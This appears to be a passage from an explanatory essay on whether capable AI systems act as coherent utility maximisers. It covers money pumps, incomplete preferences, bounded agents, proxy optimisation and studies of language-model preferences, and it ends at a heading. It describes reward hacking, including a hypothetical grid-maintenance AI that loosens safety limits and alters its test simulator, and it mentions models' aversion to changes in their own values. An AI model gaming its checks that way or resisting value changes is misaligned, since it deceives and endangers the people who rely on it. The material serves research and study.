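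Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when the points run out. Somebody could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points correspond to something real. But a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't know where to start. Another participant in the discussion replied that proving doctors should treat patients as though they had health points would be a great advance, because it would help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that health points could be useful for that, but they wouldn't help the surgeon design a liver.

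Grace has an answer to the charge that hidden preferences are meaningless. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to be there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we should expect only the second to drive off when the argument ends. So there can be a real conflict that behaviour doesn't yet show. We can easily find the couple's conflict by asking them about it. To find one in an AI system, researchers would have to know which internal parts count as wanting something, and they can't learn that from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player showed. Until they know that, Grace's prediction is reasonable but hard to test.

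### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise. Many writers had said that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must either act like a utility maximiser or risk following dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Other proofs show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from people whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but these proofs don't restrict people's preferences. The complete class theorem, a result about choosing actions based on observations, does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

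An agent can violate completeness even if it always makes a choice. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album when you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg if a dollar came with it. But you may still have no preference, and Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

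People have tried to build a money pump for these agents. Say the agent has the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent agrees, because it doesn't prefer what it has. They then offer the egg alone for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may agree again. If it does, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it won't accept the egg alone. It keeps the album instead, since it doesn't prefer the egg.

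The rule never forces an agent that can look ahead to act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. This goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then B and C are both worse than A, and an agent that knew what it would be offered would have taken A in the first place.

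The researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something strictly better. This also defeats the egg-and-album pump. However, the rule doesn't take later trades into account, so an agent that followed it would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it knew it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money pumps as arguments about rationality, objects that Thornley's rule lets unavailable options affect the agent's choice. Once the agent holds the album, it can choose only between the album and the egg, and he sees no reason why the egg with the dollar, which it can no longer have, should count against the egg. Thornley replies that he is trying to predict what AI systems will do, and they might follow the rule whether or not it meets Gustafsson's standard of rationality. A machine with a good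 memory could follow it easily. This seems enough to undercut the prediction that all capable agents will have complete preferences. But they might still close the gaps in their preferences, since that is another way to escape the pump.

Following the rule may gradually make an agent look more like a maximiser. Once it has given up the egg and dollar for the album, it acts as though it preferred the album to the egg. Thornley accepts that its choices might eventually look complete, but only after it has turned down a wide enough range of options. That could take a very long time or never happen.

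Shah objected mainly that Thornley had been unfair to the writers he criticised, since every theorem has assumptions and a summary in ordinary English will leave some out. They eventually agreed about the mathematics, including that completeness is an assumption. Leaving it out matters because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all rely on it. Even the taxi rides show only that an agent shouldn't have a *cycle* of preferences. An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but has a gap between A and C would violate transitivity without having a cycle to exploit.

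Another critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously foolish. Any group in which every member has a veto is an example. The couple who can't agree on the mountain or the sea have no joint preference, and offering free ice cream at the beach may not settle it. Wentworth had described markets in a similar way. For a single agent, leaving gaps in its preferences can save effort, because comparing every option with every other takes time. An agent that filled those gaps carelessly might create a cycle of preferences, which people really could exploit.

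Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. He objects mostly to the coherence argument's second premise.

### Whether immunity is worth the cost

Company boards often decide by majority vote, and a majority can have circular preferences even when no individual does. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Businesses still use majority votes despite fierce competition, so Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation must be small in practice, or that voting has advantages that outweigh it. I think a board that kept paying to switch between the three plans would also soon notice. Businesses seem to accept the possibility of a cycle and deal with an expensive one if it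 happens.

More intelligence may not bring an agent closer to satisfying the axioms either. In some experiments, many non-human animals came closer than people did. Bales suggests that a more intelligent agent can make finer distinctions and develop more complicated preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

He also thinks full immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it sounds. An exploitable preference does no harm until somebody learns about it, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade. Satisfying all four axioms also doesn't protect an AI from somebody who lies to it, threatens it or knows more than it does about the stock market.

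Removing every cycle from an AI's preferences to make it immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could otherwise spend on teaching it about the stock market. Comparing everything consistently also takes computation. And the correction may go against the AI's own preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to replace C with A, which is worse by the original AI's preferences.

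Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. The case against partial immunity is much weaker. If an AI trades with the public every day, people will look for its exploitable preferences and share what they find, and its owners will pay to have them fixed. He accepts that an AI in situations like this may act much like a utility maximiser.

### Do trained minds become coherent?

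*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, goes further and suggests that fully coherent minds may be unnatural. It defines *strong coherence* as having goals that never change, or choosing every action to maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals don't work like this, and the post argues that systems produced by deep learning probably won't either.

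The alternative comes from *shard theory*, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how learning produces values. It treats a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts and that rewards strengthen or weaken. The main evidence comes from evolution. Friendship, play and fear presumably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals value them for their own sake, not as a means to having more descendants. Selection for a single measure produced minds with many separate values, and training an AI on a single measure might do the same.

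DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with more training. Evolution is only one example, and it didn't produce minds by the methods that AI developers use. Still, it's a useful counterexample to the idea that rewarding one thing will produce a mind that wants one thing.

One commenter suggested that an agent could have many such values and still become more coherent, as the values interfered with each other less. For example, it would learn not to spend its dog-walking money on diamonds and then sell the diamonds at a loss to walk the dog. But it wouldn't want to become a maximiser of one function, because that would mean giving up things it cares about now. DragonGod asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that made them maximise a simple utility function. Most people presumably would not,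 for much the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to switch to staples.

Another commenter objected that such an agent could still build a maximiser, since humans are not strongly coherent and yet design new kinds of AI. Somebody could put a capable mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores each one by a fixed measure and carries out the best. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind on purpose, and that people can only find one through a search process such as training. This may be true today, but it doesn't show that a maximiser is impossible, and more capable AI systems might work out how to design one. So the post gives some reason to doubt that training will produce a maximiser by itself, but much less reason to think that nobody will ever make one.

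### The version that survives

A more modest argument can answer all these objections. It starts with an agent that already has preferences about results in the world, perhaps because of its training. If the agent or its makers can see that it is wasting something they value, and can easily correct this, it will probably come to waste less. The effect should be greatest in situations that arise often and where mistakes are serious. Bales similarly concludes that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI some way towards acting like a utility maximiser.

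If this version is right, people shouldn't expect to control an advanced AI by repeatedly exploiting its inconsistent preferences, since a trick that makes it lose something it values is unlikely to keep working. They should also expect its preferences to be coherent in some areas and not others. If someone finds a money pump, the easiest fix may be to block the trades involved and leave the underlying preferences alone. An AI that is hard to cheat in a market could therefore still be inconsistent about things nobody has tested. How coherent present language models' preferences are is an empirical question.

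Even if an AI acts as though it maximised a utility function, Bales says, we would have to know more about that function to predict that the AI will want large amounts of anything. If an AI gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on where, when or how many, it has a reason to seek resources and survive. An equally coherent AI that wants to win only its current game has much less reason to do either.

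Once people know that much about an AI's goals, they may learn more from the goals than from the theorem. Bales therefore recommends using several models of advanced AI side by side. These would include expected utility theory, looser ideas about pursuing goals, game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions, and perhaps theories from cognitive science. Suppose an AI buys steel for a factory. If it has learned from thousands of purchases, we can treat it as a utility maximiser and expect it to buy less when the price rises. Game theory might help us predict how it will bargain with a supplier that has no competitors. Neither model gives us reason to expect it to try to take over the steel industry, unless we also know that it wants as much steel as possible.

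## What changes when the maximiser has limited computation and an imperfect measure?

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still fail to find the action that best satisfies them. Finding it takes computation and a way to measure how good each option is. A bounded agent can have too little computation and an inaccurate measure, which affects how well a person can predict it.

### An ideal agent that no computer can run

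The best-known mathematical model of an ideal maximiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with no information about its surroundings. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how those surroundings work, and discards the programs that don't fit what it has observed. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI receives a numerical reward from outside at each step, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

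Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI, but admits that its one major drawback is that it can't be computed. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that AIXI would have to solve the halting problem. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and cuts each one off after a fixed time. A computer could run this version in principle, but even with a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, it would have to consider more than 10³⁰ programs.

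*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a computer can't find AIXI's choices even by successive approximation. In this method, which works for some incomputable problems, a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. One obstacle is that when two actions are exactly equally good, improving estimates may keep swapping their order for ever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and the paper shows that successive approximation can find such an agent's choices.

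Board games are finite, so a perfect move always exists and a computer could find it with enough time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) remarks that a chess program that reasons perfectly might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. With three minutes allowed per move, that would be more than 10³⁴ times the age of the universe. For Go, which has 361 points on a full-sized board, *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports that earlier programs had worked out perfect play on boards of 5×5 points and on most rectangles of up to 30 points.

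### Doing well with limited time

The economist Herbert Simon suggested that real agents *satisfice*, meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". Suppose a machine is choosing a design for a paperclip factory. Each design would make between zero and a million paperclips, with every number equally likely, and the machine loses 20,000 paperclips for each design it studies.

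If the machine takes the first design that would make at least 800,000 paperclips, it will study five designs on average and choose one that makes about 900,000. Studying them uses up 100,000, which leaves it 800,000 ahead, and no other aspiration level does better. If it requires at least 990,000, it will study a hundred designs on average and use up two million paperclips to find a factory that makes 995,000.

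A satisficer may value paperclips as much as a maximiser does, but also take into account the time and computation needed to search for a better plan. It is harder to predict because it takes the first acceptable plan it finds. If trading with the people in a valley and dismantling their farms would both meet its aspiration level, its choice depends on which plan it considers first.

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard for an agent's whole design, not only for when it stops searching. Working out the ideal amount of thinking before each decision also takes time, and is often harder than the decision itself, so they compare programs instead. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program its machine could run would do better in the situations the agent will face.

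They illustrate this with a model of automated mail sorting. In a simplified version, a letter arrives every second. A program that reads every address correctly but takes three seconds per letter will sort a third of the letters. A program that takes one second but misreads one address in ten will sort 90% of them correctly. The faster program is better, even though it makes mistakes that a person could easily spot. As with money pumps, removing a flaw can do more harm than leaving it in.

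Limited computation can also lead to completely different behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Ideal players defect in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If their memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds, they can settle into cooperating almost throughout, roughly because they can't spare the memory to exploit the ending. A prediction based on ideal players could therefore be wrong about nearly every round.

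Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee, so we can't assume that a trained system makes the best possible use of its hardware.

### Choosing by a faulty measure

An agent that has time to compare its options may still measure them badly. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and that the true value and the error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent measures some options and picks the one with the highest score.

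True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of any high score is error. The top-scoring option out of 10 scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. The top-scoring option out of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. Choosing from more options increases both the proxy's overestimate and the true value of our choice. Anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct the overestimate by halving every score, which doesn't change which option comes first.

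The result changes if extreme errors are more common. Suppose one option in a hundred also has a measuring fault, which adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its score. The last column of the table shows the true value of our choice in that case.

| Options compared | Score of the winner, no faults | True value of the winner, no faults | True value of the winner, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
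| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.01 |

If about one score in a hundred is faulty, ten options probably include no faulty scores, but a thousand usually include about ten. The winner among the thousand is then the option with the biggest fault in its score, and that option is no better than average. We do best by comparing only about twenty options.

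Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They consider accepting only options that score above some threshold, and then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough, as with the bell curve, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. The opposite happens if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than some size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. If these tails are also sufficiently heavier than those of true value, the accepted options end up no better than average. (The faults in the table stop at 1,000, so choosing from a vast number of options would eventually help again.)

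### What happens with language models

Chatbot developers make choices of this kind using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers and is trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They can have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N*, or train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its judgements, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. By the large model's standard, the answers first got better and then stalled or got worse. The early gains grew with the square root of a measure of how far the optimised answers had moved from the chatbot's original ones. For best-of-N this measure is

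ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Going from ten to a thousand should therefore roughly double the gain, as it does in the bell-curve example. But independent bell-curve errors would never make the answers worse, so the errors of these reward models must have been of some other kind.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models and found mostly light ones, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They suspect that a reward model's errors depend on the true value of the answer. For example, a reward model might overrate long answers, which would favour padding.

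Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best result each produced before the decline. In their theory, when data are the limiting factor, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results very well, but in some tests a plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, as the earlier ones did.

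The same rise and fall appears elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it when reward models chose between answers to school maths problems. Marking down unusual answers let accuracy keep improving as the number of answers grew. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that comparing more candidate actions increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high, and that choosing less strictly by score helped only modestly. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements slows the problem but helps less each time. It also calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but the mathematical work behind this claim, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), also allows for steady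 improvement, immediate decline, or a fall followed by a rise.

### How a capable machine could do worse than a useless one

If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, choosing by the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher true value can only improve an option's chance of being chosen. A proxy can do damage when whatever raises an option's score also lowers its true value.

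*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. An incompetent AI could hardly have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code changes.

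In their general argument, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. An extremely capable agent with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it, and most possible arrangements are far worse for people than the current one. A real proxy contains some information about what its designers want, so Marklund and colleagues calculated how much it needs to contain.

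In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one in a thousand is safe, that the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, and that we want a safe result at least half the time. Pointing to safe outcomes often enough takes about four bits of information. But the agent probably can't reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to cover about a billion alternatives, which takes at least four billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, with 300,000 comparisons, provided at most 300,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues think safe outcomes are much rarer than one in a thousand, which would make the requirement even larger.

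The calculation assumes that knowing whether one outcome is safe tells you nothing about any other, but somebody who knows that a blackout in March is bad can work out that one in April would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with the same value, and get a similar result if the agent can reach either everything in a group or nothing in it. That is a strong assumption, because a capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep the grid running without hurting anyone, even if it couldn't bring about one exact sequence of events. If the groups are that broad, a few bits might be enough. The theorem shows how competence could lead to catastrophe, but the likelihood depends on how well a proxy generalises.

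They also prove that an agent pursuing a proxy with limited strength can do better than the useless robot, even when the proxy contains very little information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It resembles the advice to stop at about twenty options, but the proof shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so designers would still have to find them.

### The Go champion that loses to weak players

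KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reasoned that it must still have weaknesses, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states and nobody can compute perfect play. To find them, they trained a second program to play only against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

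Training this opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe even when the ring is about to be captured. Human experts have learned this strategy and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

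A forecast from playing strength, like the one for Deep Blue, would be badly wrong about these games. KataGo has the right goal, since the rules define winning exactly, but it can't search to the end of the game. It relies instead on a neural network's estimate of who is ahead, which is a proxy for who will win. Positions that the network badly misjudges seldom arise in ordinary games, but in these games the opponent steers play towards them.

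In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. The first was by KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the trap to its training. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against all three. The table gives the results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

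| Repair | Search steps per move by the repaired program | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trap, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the trap, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Examples of the trap, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on the trap stopped the original attacker, and new attackers generally needed more computing power. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version used 512 search steps per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used rings of stones, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. These tests stop at May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

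### When the ideal is close enough

A system can come close to the ideal if it can make many attempts cheaply and check each one reliably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds as

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem three times in ten, ten attempts will include a correct answer 97% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. An observer can then be confident of the result without knowing which attempt will produce it.

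An imperfect checker can undo the benefit of making more attempts, especially on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and we use the first answer it accepts. If three attempts in ten are correct, about 90% of accepted answers will be correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, about 98% of accepted answers will be wrong, and more attempts won't reduce that share. The guide suggests that reward models stop being useful somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts, but this is only a rule of thumb because the limit depends on how good the reward model is.

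A paperclip maximiser can improve its wire-bending tool by building a thousand designs and counting the paperclips each one makes, so we can expect it to end up with a very good tool. If it is deciding whether to seize a steelworks, it has only its own estimate of how each plan would turn out, and it may get only one attempt, against people who will react to what it does. If it compares a thousand such plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will probably be too high, unless the machine has learned to correct for this.

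## Do language models choose as though they had one utility function?

A language model produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next word or part of a word. If the coherence argument holds for such a system, its choices should fit a utility function better as it becomes more capable. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by making models choose between thousands of pairs of options. When they write that a model "prefers" an option, they mean it tends to choose that option, and they usually leave open whether the model wants anything.

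### Thousands of forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. They report 23 models in the main text but list 33 in the appendix. The smallest was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest open model was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The proprietary models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

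A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *random-utility model*. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The chance that it picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

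where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model picks the kayak about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, and the researchers check them against choices left out of the fitting.

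Larger models were more decisive, their choices fitted a utility function better, and they had fewer cycles like the taxi passenger's. The largest models produced a cycle in less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from a model that tossed a coin for each pair.

The basic result seems to replicate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, using narrower sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and government policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices between new pairs of outcomes.

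### What a good fit shows

Unlike Shah's construction, which scores whatever an agent does as ideal and so fits any choices, the random-utility model could easily fail to fit a language model's choices. It has two numbers for each of 500 outcomes, so 1,000 numbers have to account for the choices between 124,750 possible pairs. No set of means can reproduce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A good fit is therefore evidence about how the language model answers.

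Choices that fit a utility function are limited evidence of values. A program that always picks the longer of two sentences would, apart from ties, make choices that contain no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly, but nobody would expect it to try to lengthen sentences. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that language models respond to more than surface features such as length. GPT-4o ranked the outcomes in much the same order when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or changed the option labels. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.

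The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, whereas an ideal maximiser with those utilities would name it every time.

The fitted utilities also don't look much like a paperclip maximiser's. For lives saved, utility often fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* very well, where *N* is the number of lives. On such a curve, the hundredth life adds only about a hundredth as much utility as the first, and going from one life to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The curves also implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This is disturbing, though the curve is so flat that a fairly modest difference in utility produces a large ratio of lives.

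Two other findings bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, the opposite of the usual forecast. But they were also more averse to outcomes in which their own strong preferences had reversed, much as a paperclip maximiser would object to wanting staples. Mazeika and colleagues say this aversion does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

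### When the answer is always "A"

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model answers "A" in both orders to express indifference, because the prompt gives it no other way to do so. The utility function fitted much better when they averaged the two orders, which counted such a pair as 50–50.

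Their interpretation is plausible, but an agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps would give the same answers. A small bonus could distinguish a gap from a tie, as with the Fabergé egg, but $1,000 and $10,000 are too far from $3,000 to do so. The difference matters because averaging results across the two orders treats every gap as a tie, which makes incomplete preferences look complete.

Other researchers treat choosing by position as a fault. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by Buchanan and Foster, sets out conditions that a model's answers should meet before anyone reads them as stable preferences. One is that the model should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option, so a model that always says "A" fails, whatever the reason.

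### Improving one of the options

In June 2026, a group led by the philosopher Seth Lazar published a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). They reasoned that a model that picks A over B should still pick A if A gets better. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, which made a "ladder" of seven with the original. One change they give as an example is from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

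They kept 100 ladders and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. They ran each comparison 20 times, ten with the statements in each order. Each ladder gives 30 curves, one for each of the other statements. A curve shows how often the model picked the ladder's statement as that statement improved from version 1 to version 7, and it passes if it never goes down. The two curves below are adapted from illustrations in the paper.

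| Times picked out of 20, by version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because the model picked version 5 one fewer time than version 4. The next table gives the share of each model's 3,000 curves that passed. With reasoning turned on, the model works through the question before it answers.

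| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly improved the results of all three GPT-5.4 models, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Size did not predict the results well. Mini beat Standard both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1, a much older model with eight billion parameters, passed 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard did with it.

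The failures are odd because the models could distinguish better versions from worse ones. In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 99.0% of the time. But ranking version 5 above version 4, for example, did not reliably carry over when it compared each of them with something else.

### How much a failed curve proves

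A curve has six steps and fails if it dips even slightly at any of them. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 41.3% would mean a dip at about one step in seven. The same curves do much better on less strict measures. On average, the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93% of the variation, and 77% of curves had a statistically reliable upward trend.

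Some dips could be chance. Suppose a model's true rates exactly matched the passing curve above, and each of its 20 answers were an independent draw. Random variation would then produce at least one dip more than half the time, so a perfectly orderly model would usually fail. The experiment was less noisy than this because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer. They report that most results were close to 0 or 20. They also define a count of only statistically reliable dips, which would be a fairer headline figure than the strict pass rate.

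A dip also doesn't have to be a contradiction. Ajayi and colleagues describe the problem as a cycle, in which a model picks A over B and the improved A over A, but B over the improved A. This requires the curve to fall from above one half to below it. A model that picks the ladder's statement 18 times out of 20, and then 17, still prefers it both times. The random-utility model even allows such a fall, so a language model could fit Mazeika and colleagues' description exactly and still fail this ladder. If version 4 has a mean utility of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and version 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5, then against a statement with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, version 4 wins 84% of the time and version 5 only 80%.

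In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that ignored the ladder and always picked the other statement would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves rose reliably, so at least 22% passed without a reliable rise. Many of these may be sensible, since no improvement to a generator should make it preferable to saving a thousand lives, but they are not evidence that the model tracks improvements.

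The ladders depend on language models. Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 helped to reduce 146 ladders to 100. A program counted the answers, so neither model marked them. But Opus 4.6 scored highest on ladders it had written, and it might have scored lower on someone else's. GPT-5.5 also had to judge whether each step of a ladder changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed and 22 clearly failed. Ajayi and colleagues kept inconclusive ones, which make up at least 91 of the final 100. If an "improvement" also changed something else, a dip might be reasonable. The tested models agreed almost perfectly about which version was better, which makes this less worrying, although they could all have missed the same problem.

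The paper finds the lowest pass rates for religion and personal freedom, and suggests this is because the models have absorbed people's disagreements about these subjects. That explanation is a guess, since only one ladder covers religion and three cover personal freedom.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single ranking summarises a capable model's choices fairly well, which is consistent with the upward trends in the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues found that the ranking is too rough to predict reliably how a model will respond to a small change in one option. Someone could use it to predict that a model will choose curing a disease over a kayak, but it is much less reliable for predicting what happens if the kayak gets a better paddle. The ladders also cast doubt on whether coherence keeps growing among models that are already capable.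 They are weaker evidence about the original trend, which started from models far smaller than any that Lazar's group tested.

### Choices the model has to carry out

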